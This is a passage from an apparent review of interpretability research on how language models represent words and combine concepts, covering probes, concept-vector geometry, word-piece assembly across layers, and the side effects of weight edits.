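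The probes' success is also weaker evidence of composition than it seems, because a probe could beat a random baseline using information about single words. In AddOne, the word "alleged" is enough to predict that the inference fails. In the PLANE examples, "red" and "small" behave differently whatever the noun, so a probe could succeed by adding a score for the adjective to a score for the type of inference. "Trenchcoat" and "turncoat" are single words whose meanings a network can store. To show that the probes found more than information about single words, the experiments would need a comparison with the words alone or a test on unseen adjectives.

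Other evidence links representations more closely to whether a model combines concepts correctly. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the angles between a model's vectors for separate concepts to predict which combinations it would get wrong. If a network stores two concepts along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and both are present, reading the first with a dot product gives 1.8 instead of 1, because the second adds 0.8. If the vectors were at right angles, the second would add nothing. Lu and colleagues tested the prediction for small transformers trained on SCAN commands, for two-hop questions and for facts in several languages. In all three settings, the models combined concepts more reliably when the vectors were further apart. The prediction doesn't require running the model on the combined input, but the evidence is still correlational, because the same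 training examples could both separate the vectors and teach the model to combine the concepts.

### Where depth and intervention disagree

The evidence is most consistent for the earliest layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that attention gathers the pieces of a word in the first two or three layers. Merging the pieces by averaging did the most damage at the first layer in three of the four models in the table, as expected if the network still had to assemble the words.

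By a quarter of the way through the network, the two kinds of evidence conflict. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the hidden state at a word's last piece came to represent the whole word. Yet Llama3-8B lost 94.6% of its correct answers when Aljaafari and colleagues kept only the last pieces at that depth, compared with 5.9% when they averaged the pieces. Both findings could be right if later layers still use the earlier pieces after the last one represents the word. But Aljaafari and colleagues removed only about a tenth of the positions, and the loss of nearly every answer seems too extreme to be explained by lost word meaning. The sudden absence of those positions may itself have disrupted the model.

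Results for the middle layers differ depending on how the hidden states are read. Dhar and colleagues' probes usually did best there, and Parley's most abstract symbol became readable there. But the same layers did poorly on the triplet tests and many of the semantic tasks in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. A probe can ignore differences in wording but the triplet test can't, so the same layer could do well on one and badly on the other.

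The same paper has some evidence that wording affects a model's output as well as its distances. The researchers edited a model's weights to change one fact, then asked about unrelated facts. The model's top answer changed for 56.6% of the questions worded similarly to the edited one and 49.3% of the others. Because the edit changed the weights, the result doesn't show which layer's word information was responsible.
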